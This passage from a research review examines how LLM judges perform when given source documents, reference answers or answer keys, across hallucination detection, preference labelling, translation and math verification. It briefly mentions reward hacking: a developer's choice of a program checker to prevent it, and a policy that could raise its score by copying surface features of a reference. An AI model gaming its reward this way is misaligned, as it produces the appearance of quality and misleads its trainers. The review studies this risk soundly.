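The judge kept 98% of its recall when it had only the most relevant sentences, which made up 11% of the source. It also kept 94% when it had everything except those sentences, so the recall results are not strong evidence for selecting passages. False alarms are more informative, because they rose by about a tenth with only the relevant sentences but nearly tripled with only the rest. Only 33 of the 166 answers were free of errors and each test ran once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

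Numbering the sentences and asking for a citation reduced false alarms by 14% and lowered recall by half a point. This change is easy to make, and the citation also lets a person check the complaint.

In a separate test, adding irrelevant documents to the correct source lowered recall only slightly, from 92.3% to 90.3% with two, 88.7% with five and 87.3% with ten. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* also found that irrelevant information barely affected most safety judges. A retrieval system that returns some irrelevant passages is therefore less of a problem than one that misses the relevant passage.

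Kumar and colleagues built the graph in the table from a different kind of judge, a small model that only checks whether one statement follows from another. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this judge found about as many errors as Gemini (93% against 92%) with fewer false alarms (5.6 against 7.5). But giving its graph to Gemini as text multiplied Gemini's false alarms by more than five. The small model also handled paraphrase badly, flagging 92% of the correct summaries in HaluEval.

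Asking the judge to restate the source before judging did not help either. On HaluEval's summaries, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful. Accuracy was slightly lower again in a control where the judge restated its instructions instead, so the extra writing may have lowered accuracy more than any errors in the restatement did.

Telling the judge what counts as an error had a separate benefit. In a test of every combination of these elements, the source accounted for Gemini's entire gain in recall, while a list of requirements removed the most false alarms, 3.59 per error-free answer. Kumar and colleagues arrived at this breakdown after their original prediction failed, so it needs to be confirmed on new data.

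### Revising answers on a blind judge's advice

A policy in training learns from its judge's verdicts, so wrong verdicts can change its behaviour as well as mismeasure it. Kumar and colleagues studied a simpler case in which a model revised its own response after reading the judge's complaints. They checked the IFEval and GSM8K results with a program or an answer key. For HaluEval, they compared each revised answer with the known answer, using a small model where the wording differed.

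| After one revision | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers correct | GSM8K solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge's complaints | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Instruction to revise, no complaints | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge's complaints | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Errors reported by the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind judge's complaints led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that they had already met. When told only to revise, the models fixed 98 and broke 56. Repeating the blind feedback made the responses worse. On a subset of 300, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds.

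This was an extreme test, because the blind judge on IFEval did not see the instruction the response was supposed to follow. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not requirements such as format and length, as if a developer had put those in a separate prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

The harm was less clear on the other datasets. On HaluEval, the blind judge saw the question but not the supporting text, and its feedback did about as much damage as an instruction to revise with no feedback. On GSM8K, that instruction did by far the most damage because the model changed many solutions that were already right.

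Having the source did not guarantee useful feedback. With Gemini as judge, informed feedback produced small gains on IFEval and HaluEval and a small loss on GSM8K. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it raised scores by 7, 16 and 6 points, while blind feedback again lowered all three. These figures do not carry over directly to RLAIF, because a preference label contains no specific complaint for a model to act on. They do suggest that false alarms can do more harm than missed errors when a system acts on verdicts.

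### Comparing two responses to a document

In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses, the task that preference labelling requires. Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, has 2,000 pairs of responses based on documents. The judge always receives the document and applies four criteria in a fixed order of priority. It first considers whether each response was right to answer or to decline, then how faithful it is to the document, how complete it is, and how concise it is.

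Some of the correct choices come from existing human annotations. For the rest, the researchers had a language model write or alter a response to make it worse in a particular way. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better response in both orders of presentation, so random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's o1 did best, with 55.3%.

| What makes one response better | o1 on questions | o1 on summaries |
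|---|---|---|
| It answers, and the document contains the answer | 96.0% | – |
| It declines, and the document lacks the answer | 48.4% | – |
| It is more faithful | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| It is more complete | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| It is more concise | 15.3% | 27.0% |

The low average partly reflects this strict scoring. o1 was right in at least one order on 68.3% of pairs, so giving half a point for each contradiction raises its score to about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that judges are more often inconsistent than consistently wrong. This is true of some weaker judges but not of o1, which contradicted itself on 13% of pairs and chose the worse response in both orders on 32%.

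Many of these errors have little to do with reading the document. o1 scored 15.3% on conciseness, which is below chance and suggests that it preferred the longer answer despite instructions not to. The document matters most for faithfulness, and o1 did much better there, at least for questions. Judges also tended to do worse on longer documents, but length may not be the only cause. In the faithfulness pairs, the documents for summaries are about four times as long as those for questions, but summarizing is also a different task from answering questions.

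Judges often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. GPT-4o checked the explanations for six judges' correct verdicts to see whether each verdict was based on the right criterion. Accuracy was about 20 points lower when only verdicts that met this test were counted as correct. Completeness and conciseness accounted for most of the difference.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,600 of the benchmark's pairs, which made it better at recognising correct refusals, faithful responses and complete responses. But every judge on the benchmark has the document, so none of these results measures how much having the document helps.

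*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) comes closer to measuring this on preference data. It describes using GPT-5 mini to score how closely a rejected response matched the preferred one in its facts, with and without the source article. Of the pairs that looked nearly equivalent without the article, about 36% scored below 0.7 with it. The article seems to have helped the judge detect differences that it could not detect without it. However, the scoring with the article also penalised rejected responses that used less of the article's wording, which may account for part of the drop. The result also does not show that the scores became more accurate.

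A judge may also see that a response cites a document without seeing the document itself. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), judges' preferences between responses with citations differ substantially from people's and sometimes depend on superficial features such as the year of the cited work. The paper recommends giving judges access to the cited documents, which human labellers can look up themselves.

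The way a benchmark determines correct preferences can hide the benefit of giving a judge the source document. *LongRM* (2025) tests judges on documents of different lengths, but takes its correct preferences from automatic measures. For summaries it uses ROUGE-L, which rewards wording that matches a reference summary. A judge that uses the document to pick a faithful summary in different words could therefore lose points.

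### Translation judges

Translation is the only task where researchers have repeatedly compared how judges perform when given the source, a reference or both. The source is the original sentence, and the reference is a human translation of it. A judge has to work across two languages to compare the response with the source, but the reference is in the same language as the response.

In *Lost in the Source Language*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave judges each combination of material and measured how often the judges ranked two translation systems in the same order as human experts did.

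| Judge | Translation only | With source | With reference | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.7% | 80.7% | 88.7% | 84.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.6% | 64.6% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% | 78.8% | 74.8% |

All four judges did best with the reference alone and worse when they were also given the source. The two smallest did worse with the source than with only the translation. Huang and colleagues conclude that these models were poor at comparing text across languages. The judges could still rank systems fairly well from the translation alone, probably because fluent translations also tend to be accurate.

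More capable models can make better use of the source. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with models that reason at length before answering. Their overall score is the average of agreement with experts on whole systems and agreement on individual translations.

| Judge | With source | With reference | With both |
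|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 68.8 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| QwQ 32B | 68.3 | 66.9 | 67.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 61.1 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 54.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |

The two large models did best with the source alone, and the two small ones with the reference alone. Adding a reference to the source lowered the large models' scores by about one point, much less than the drop Kumar and colleagues found on news summaries. Zhan and colleagues point out that the experts had worked from the source without a reference, so a judge with the source had the same evidence as the people it was supposed to match. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues used the same kind of expert ratings and found the opposite.

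Two newer studies suggest that a reference now makes little difference to a judge that has the source. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), adding a reference changed Gemini 3 Flash's correlation with human ratings by less than 0.07, in no consistent direction. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports small gains on all five measures, the largest for fidelity, from 0.41 to 0.46. Its texts contain culturally specific terms, and a reference can supply accepted translations that the judge may not know.

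Kumar and colleagues' translation results give less support for including the source. Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the original English sentence lowered its recall by 7 points on German translations and 11 points on Russian ones. They suggest that the source made the model focus on meaning at the expense of other errors, in languages it handles less well than English. They did not test this on another model, and recall alone does not show whether the judge also raised fewer false alarms.

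*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) argues that a judge should rely on the source even where using a reference gives better agreement with people. Its example is the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. A human translator may have to choose one reading, and a judge that relies on that translation will mark the other reading as an error, even though the source supports both.

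Gain and colleagues tested whether three metrics, models trained specifically to score translations, depend more on the source or the reference. They took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated sentence. The score from COMET, a widely used metric, fell from 0.88 to 0.84 with the wrong source and to 0.45 with the wrong reference. XCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24 reacted strongly to both changes, but were on average 1.5 and 1.3 times as sensitive to the reference as to the source. The test doesn't measure how often this dependence leads to a wrong verdict, since references in normal use are rarely unrelated to the source. The researchers suggest that language-model judges could assess a translation against the source before seeing the reference, but say this would need testing.

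## Judging with a reference answer

Most requests to a chatbot don't come with an article or a video, so a developer who wants to give the judge something to check responses against will usually have to use a reference answer. Reference answers can make judges much more accurate, but mostly when the judge is weak or the request has one right answer. The gain also depends on the prompt's instructions for using the reference.

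### The first tests

Zheng and colleagues tried references in 2023 because GPT-4 was poor at marking mathematics, including elementary problems that it could solve when asked directly. They had it compare two models' answers to ten questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 comparisons. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem first, within the same prompt, cut this to 6, but it often repeated mistakes from the answers it was marking. When it solved the problem separately and then received its own solution as a reference, the number fell to 3. GPT-4 had written the reference itself, so the benefit came from solving the problem before it saw the wrong answers.

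*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested the same technique on LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. In 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong response tends to look more attractive. For many of these, the correct response is a weak model's answer to the instruction, and the wrong one is a more polished answer to a similar but different instruction. Experts agreed with each other on 94% of a sample of pairs, far more than on most preference data.

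With a basic prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly 77.2% of the time. Adding a few general rules, such as putting the instruction ahead of everything else, raised accuracy to 83.7%. Adding GPT-4's own answer as a reference raised it to 85.2%, so the rules helped about four times as much as the reference. On the 100 ordinary pairs, the reference made no difference.

In both studies the judge wrote its own references, whereas *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used answers written by people. Its benchmark covers eleven kinds of task. Four annotators labelled each of 1,752 pairs of model responses without seeing the human-written answer. The researchers measured how often a judge agreed with the majority of three annotators; a fourth annotator did so 67.0% of the time. Giving the judge the human-written answer raised agreement from 59.4% to 62.6% for GPT-4 and from 66.2% to 67.9% for Llama-3.1-70B,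 but lowered it from 58.7% to 56.8% for the smallest judge.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Task | No reference | Human answer as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a given text | 64.8% | 73.0% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 66.8% | 73.8% |
| Writing to order | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| Extracting information | 69.7% | 75.6% |
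| Combining several documents | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Classification | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| Rewriting | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarizing | 68.0% | 66.9% |
| Brainstorming | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% |

Each row covers only about 160 pairs, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. A single answer is probably a poor guide to brainstorming, since another list of ideas can be just as good. The fall on fact checking is harder to explain, especially because GPT-4 improved on the same task. Lyu and colleagues conclude that models differ in how well they use references.

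### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, thought these gains were modest because the prompts gave the judge too little guidance. The LLMBar prompt simply includes the reference, labelled as the work of a strong AI assistant. The researchers wrote two new prompts that make the reference central.

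The first prompt, RefEval, asks which response follows the instruction better and presents the reference as an example of success. The judge should check facts against the reference, consider what makes it helpful and natural, and compare how closely each response matches it. The prompt discourages anything in a response "that goes beyond what is present in the Reference Output" and also asks for brevity. The second prompt, RefMatch, asks only which response is more similar to the reference, but shared words or formatting don't count if the response fails to follow the instruction.

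Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters served as judges. The test pairs came from five human-labelled sources: the two parts of LLMBar, MT-Bench, HREF, and InstruSum, which contains summaries written to specific instructions. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote the references. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

| Prompt | Reference | LLMBar ordinary | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | HREF | Average |
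|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | No | 83.1% | 61.7% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| LLMBar | Yes | 85.5% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% | 74.0% |
| HREF | No | 84.1% | 54.0% | 76.5% | 70.8% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| HREF | Yes | 85.3% | 62.3% | 76.5% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| New prompt | No | 83.4% | 67.8% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 73.7% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 84.6% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 80.4% | 77.7% |
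| RefEval | Yes | 86.8% | 74.9% | 76.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 79.1% |

The headline gain of 6.8 points compares RefEval with the LLMBar prompt without a reference. The researchers' own reference-free prompt scored 1.4 points more than the LLMBar one, so that part of the gain doesn't come from references. The other 5.4 points come from the reference and the instructions about it combined. Adding the same references to the older prompts raised scores by only 1.7 and 2.3 points, so the instructions seem to matter at least as much as the reference.

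It is less clear which instructions matter. The HREF prompt already had the judge compare each response with the reference for accuracy, naturalness and faithfulness to the instruction. RefEval mainly adds instructions to favour responses close to the reference and mark down those that go beyond it. A variant of RefEval replaced both with LLMBar's rules and a question about whether each response was as effective as the reference. It averaged 75.2%, nearly four points below RefEval. The wording differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that much of RefEval's advantage comes from rewarding responses that resemble the reference.

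On MT-Bench, references made almost no difference. They did not change the scores of the two older prompts, and RefEval scored only 0.2 points more than the HREF prompt without a reference. RefEval's apparent gain of 5.8 points over the new reference-free prompt arises because that prompt did unusually badly on MT-Bench. It asks for brief answers, which may not suit a benchmark of open-ended conversations. Using the best of the three reference-free prompts for each dataset would give an average of 75.3%, reducing RefEval's lead to 3.8 points.

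The choice of tasks also favours references. Shi and colleagues used only five of HREF's eleven categories: classification, questions about a given text, extraction, writing text on request and rewriting. They left out summarizing because InstruSum already covered it, and brainstorming and open questions partly because they are more subjective. These are reasonable grounds, but Llama-3.1-70B had improved with a reference in all five categories they kept, and they left out all four where it had got worse.

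Kumar and colleagues found that a reference summary made their judge flag many correct sentences, but RefEval improved accuracy on InstruSum by 3.5 points. One likely reason is that the judge had to choose between two summaries. If it penalizes everything the reference leaves out, both summaries lose credit, and the penalties partly cancel out.

### Weak judges gain most

The benefit varied greatly from judge to judge.

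| Judge | New prompt, no reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| GLM-4-9B | 77.3% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.1% | 84.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 85.9% |

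The three judges that were best without a reference changed by between −0.9 and +1.2 points when given one. The average gain across all the judges in this comparison was 4.2 points, less than the 5.4 in the main results, and Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference. On MT-Bench, the two largest judges did worse with RefEval (79.5%) than with any of the three reference-free prompts (81.1% to 82.9%).

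A weak judge with a GPT-4o reference benefits from some of GPT-4o's ability. GPT-4o scored 86.8% as a judge without a reference, more than any of the eleven judges scored with one. But a developer needs only one reference per request, however many responses are compared, so using the weaker judge can still be cheaper. References helped in much the same way when the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 5. The eleven judges' average accuracy rose from 67.8% to 73.6%, and the average for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 rose from 80.0% to 81.7%.

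References also made the judges agree more often, on 81.4% of pairs instead of 76.6%. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the reference gives the judges a shared basis for their decisions, but judges that become more accurate will agree more often anyway. By the formula used earlier for human labellers, two judges with independent errors would agree 61.2% of the time if each were 73.7% accurate and 66.9% if each were 79.1% accurate. That rise of 5.7 points is larger than the 4.8 observed, so the extra agreement adds little to the evidence from accuracy. A faulty reference could also increase agreement by leading every judge to the same wrong answer.

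GPT-4o's accuracy barely improved with references it had written itself, from 86.8% without RefEval to 87.6% with it. To test whether better references would help, a researcher rewrote some of them by hand for LLMBar's adversarial pairs, without seeing the responses or the correct choices. GPT-4o's accuracy on these pairs was 85.4% with no reference, 86.8% with its own references and 88.4% with the rewritten ones included.

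This result depends on very few pairs. Only 23 references were rewritten, all for pairs that GPT-4o had previously judged wrongly, so its accuracy could hardly fall. Its gain of 1.6 points amounts to about five of the 319 pairs. GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each improved by 1.8 or 1.9 points. Their gains are better evidence because the pairs were not selected for those judges' mistakes, although their errors probably overlap with GPT-4o's.

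### Training on labels made with references

Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to label training data. They had DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model than those they were training, write a reference answer to each of 60,000 instructions, which cost about $40 in total. They trained two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model learned to imitate the references directly. In the second, it wrote five answers to each instruction, then judged all ten pairs of its own answers with the reference available. This took 600,000 comparisons. For each instruction, the answers with the best and worst average results formed one preference label, and the researchers trained the model on these labels with DPO.

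To isolate the effect of the reference, they repeated the second stage with the same model judging without it. They also tried three other sources of labels. ROUGE measures how much a text's wording overlaps with the reference, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the two. ArmoRM, a strong reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference data, doesn't use the reference.

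AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks in the table, measure how a model's answers compare with GPT-4's, according to an AI judge.

| Training | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| First stage only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Second stage with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
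| Second stage with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Second stage, own judge, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Second stage, own judge, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Second stage with ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Giving the judge the reference raised AlpacaEval scores by an average of 5.3 points and Arena-Hard scores by 3.6. The smallest gain, 2.3 points for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margin of error. Most of the total improvement came from other steps. Imitating the references accounted for 29 points of Llama's 48-point rise on AlpacaEval, judging itself without references added another 14, and judging itself with them added the last 6. The reward model ArmoRM did about as well as RefEval, so a developer with a good reward model may not need references for judging.

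This is one of the few experiments that measured both the accuracy of labels and the resulting policy. With RefEval, Llama-3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 72.3% to 77.5% on human-labelled pairs, and the policy trained on its labels improved as well. The link between the two results is indirect, because the human-labelled pairs came from many different models, while in training the judge compared five answers by the same model, which are presumably harder to tell apart. The researchers had also trained the judge on the references by then, and they did not measure its accuracy again.

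A second run used references by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. Giving Llama's judge these references added only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard, more than three times the gain from DeepSeek-V3's better references. Shi and colleagues conclude that even weaker references help, but such a large jump suggests that scores can vary a good deal between training runs. If so, the average gains of 5.3 and 3.6 points are also uncertain.

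### Quality or resemblance

A judge that favours responses resembling the reference will often be right, because good answers to the same request tend to be similar, but it will be wrong whenever the better response takes a different approach. In training, the policy could then raise its score by copying features of the reference without becoming more helpful or accurate.

Several results show that much of the benefit comes from judging how closely a response resembles the reference. RefMatch, in which the judge considers only similarity to the reference, was just 1.4 points less accurate than RefEval. The two were almost equally accurate on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, even though those pairs were designed to catch judges that rely on appearances. In many of them, the wrong response answers a different instruction, so it will differ from any reference that answers the right one. Lyu and colleagues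 found that a simple measure of similarity to the human answer, with no judge, agreed with people 62.5% of the time, more often than GPT-4 did without a reference and about as often as it did with one.

Similarity to the reference answer is a worse guide for a capable judge. With RefMatch, GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.6%, two points lower than with no reference, probably because GPT-4o could already recognise good responses that differ from the reference.

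In training, ROUGE rewards answers simply for sharing wording with the reference. For both models, it produced about 60% of RefEval's second-stage gain on Arena-Hard, but only 10–13% on AlpacaEval. RefEval's labels must therefore contain something useful beyond shared wording, though they could still reflect other similarities to DeepSeek-V3's answers, such as structure, tone and level of detail.

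AI-graded benchmarks are badly suited to settling this, because their judges may reward the same features. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, and Shi and colleagues cite these results among their reasons for choosing it. A policy that becomes more like DeepSeek-V3 should therefore score higher, whether the benchmark's judge rewards substance or style. In Lyu and colleagues' study, every judge strongly preferred model-written responses to human-written ones, which suggests that AI judges share some preferences.

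An experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows that an AI judge's ratings of a model can rise a lot without the model gaining much knowledge. They trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 high-quality chatbot conversations. GPT-4's rating of its answers rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The researchers concluded that the model had quickly learned a style that GPT-4 prefers. People may prefer that style too, and a model that holds a conversation properly is more useful than one that doesn't.

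There is some evidence that RefEval's labels improved substance as well. Accuracy rose on the human-labelled tests, which did not depend on an AI judge's taste. When Shi and colleagues divided the benchmark questions by type, references helped both models substantially on coding and mathematics, where an answer is more likely to be right or wrong. On creative tasks, the benefit was smaller for Qwen but still considerable for Llama. However, AI judges graded these answers too. Having people compare the two finished policies, or testing both on problems with known answers, would have been more convincing.

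### Long reports and newer judges

The judges in these experiments are now old, and most of the responses they compared were short. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, on outputs averaging more than 9,000 tokens. The references were correct answers, expert-written reports or other evidence relevant to the task. The table gives the average accuracy of eight judges, counting Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning as two.

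| What the judge assesses | No reference | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a long solution reaches the right answer | 54.9% | 81.7% |
| Research reports, first set | 54.8% | 62.7% |
| Research reports, second set | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 54.5% | 60.9% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58.1% | 54.3% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 51.6% | 50.3% |

Overall accuracy rose by 6 points, but about three quarters of the gain came from the first row, where the judge only has to compare a final answer with the correct one. For the first set of research reports, a rubric helped more than a reference, raising accuracy to 70.8%. Judges given both a rubric and a reference did slightly worse on average than those given the reference alone.

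Length may explain some of the poor results. Prompts that combined long outputs with references and rubrics were sometimes too long for a model to read, and Chen and colleagues counted these failures as errors. The judges also had trouble finding what mattered in a long report. Without a reference, one judge gave 9.26 out of 10 to a chemistry report that barely addressed the user's question, while people gave it 5.87.

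### Checking answers against a key

References are most useful when a question has a known answer. Developers now train reasoning models on large sets of such questions and reward each response that reaches the right result. Either a fixed program or an AI judge checks each response against the correct answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 chose a program to prevent reward hacking, while those of Seed1.5-Thinking chose an AI judge to get more precise rewards.

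*VerifyBench* contains 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people checked every response. The judge sees one response at a time, with or without the known answer, and decides whether the response is correct.

| Judge | No reference | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 83.3% |
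| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.4% | 61.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.5% | 44.2% |

The gains are much larger than those on open-ended requests, and both weak and capable judges benefit. Qwen3-8B with the reference answer easily beat Qwen3-32B without it. Only the smallest model gained nothing, presumably because it couldn't make the comparison. Like Kumar and colleagues' balanced accuracies, these figures can be read as label accuracy on pairs with one right and one wrong response. Qwen3-32B's improvement would then increase the fitted reward gap from 1.32 to 3.13.

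Comparing an answer with a reference can still be difficult. Judges often rejected correct sets of values because they were in a different order from the reference, or correct formulas because they weren't simplified. These errors also come from judging by resemblance, since the judge treats a difference in form as a difference in substance. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly, but only 78.1% of equations.

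Units cause similar trouble. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of how three judges marked mathematics answers. Gemma-2-27B accepted 15% of incorrect answers and rejected no correct ones. GPT-4o rejected 10% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 4% of incorrect answers. All these errors involved units. The samples were small, at 100 judgements per model, but they show that two judges with the same answer key can err in opposite directions.

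Fixed programs avoid this sort of leniency, but they can fail when an answer has an unexpected format. The widely used math-verify scored 85.6% on *VerifyBench*'s numerical answers but about 52%, close to guessing, on answers in words. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern-matching rules failed to extract an answer from 0.1% of the 70-billion-parameter model Apertus's responses to an easy multiple-choice science test, and from 21.2% of its responses to GPQA, a much harder one. A program that treats such failures as wrong answers would penalise the model for its formatting.

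Yan and colleagues also built a harder test of 1,000 responses on which five good judges had split three to two. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 93.2% on the main test to 72.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.3% to 54.7%. Only 291 of these responses are correct, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The low scores therefore come largely from accepting wrong answers, and Yan and colleagues found that larger models were especially prone to this. Llama-3.3-70B was also at a disadvantage because it was one of the five judges used to pick the cases. Training a model specifically to check answers helped a great deal. CompassVerifier-3B, which was trained this way and has only 3 billion parameters, scored 84.6%.

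More accurate checking also tended to produce better models in training. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems five times, once with math-verify as the checker and once with each of four AI judges, whose scores on *VerifyBench* ranged from 61% to 95%. Training with the two most accurate judges produced large improvements on three mathematics tests, while training with weak judges could make the model worse. These tests have their own answer keys, so a model can't do well on them merely by matching a judge's preferences. However, five checkers are too few to establish how closely the trained model's quality follows checking accuracy, and all five had the correct answers, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of the reference itself.

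## Who writes the context, and in what form

The questions in *VerifyBench* came with known answers. Most requests have no known answer, so a developer must get the context from people, a stronger model or the judge itself. Studies that vary who writes the context suggest that its correctness matters most. A judge's own text is therefore a poor substitute for outside context on the questions where the judge needs help.

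### References that people have checked

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) examined the reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. GPT-4 had written them, and 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). Because of a sign error, the reference gives the area as zero instead of 3 and wrongly describes the points as lying on a line, so a judge that relies on it will reject every correct answer.

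The researchers corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with expert-written answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three annotators marked each response as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human-checked reference. They marked single responses and also chose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and if their two choices contradicted each other, the result counted as a tie.

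The table shows how well the judges agreed with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1-p_o}{1-p_e},$$

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Single: none | Single: own | Single: human | Pairs: none | Pairs: own | Pairs: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
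| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Krumdick and colleagues report that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with poor ones. This held for single responses, where Qwen2.5-7B with human references scored 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own scored 0.52. On pairs, which are closer to preference labelling, GPT-4o led by 0.64 to 0.56, although the two had almost the same F1. Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-4o on pairs when they had the human references. A better reference can clearly make up for a somewhat weaker judge, but the evidence for a much weaker one is mixed.

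Human references helped most on questions the judge could not answer. Replacing GPT-4o's own reference with the human one raised $\kappa$ from 0.78 to 0.86 on pairs from questions it had answered correctly, and from 0.14 to 0.80 on pairs from questions it had got wrong.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the annotators worked from the same human references as the judge. Under their guidelines, they had to "enter the grade as if the reference is correct" and reject a response if its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference. A judge with that reference would tend to agree with them even about a valid response that took a different route. But the questions have definite answers and people had verified the references, so this is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

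A correct reference does not seem to need a human author. Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that people judged GPT-4o to have answered correctly and used its answers as references. Agreement was 0.61 with these references, 0.69 with human-written ones and 0.46 with none. The difference between 0.61 and 0.69 could be due to chance. References that people had deliberately made wrong reduced agreement to 0.21. Developers can therefore have people check a model's answers, which should usually be quicker than writing new ones.

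The judges also did more than measure similarity to the reference. Standard measures of similarity to the human reference scored at most 0.38 on the pairs, lower than the weakest judge given that reference. Five leading reward models scored between 0.24 and 0.44 without a reference.

Newer judges may gain less. *L2-Bench* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 48 tasks in second-language teaching. A prompt with a reference did at least as well as a plain prompt, but one that also asked for step-by-step reasoning did worse than both. The sample is too small to show whether the reference helped.

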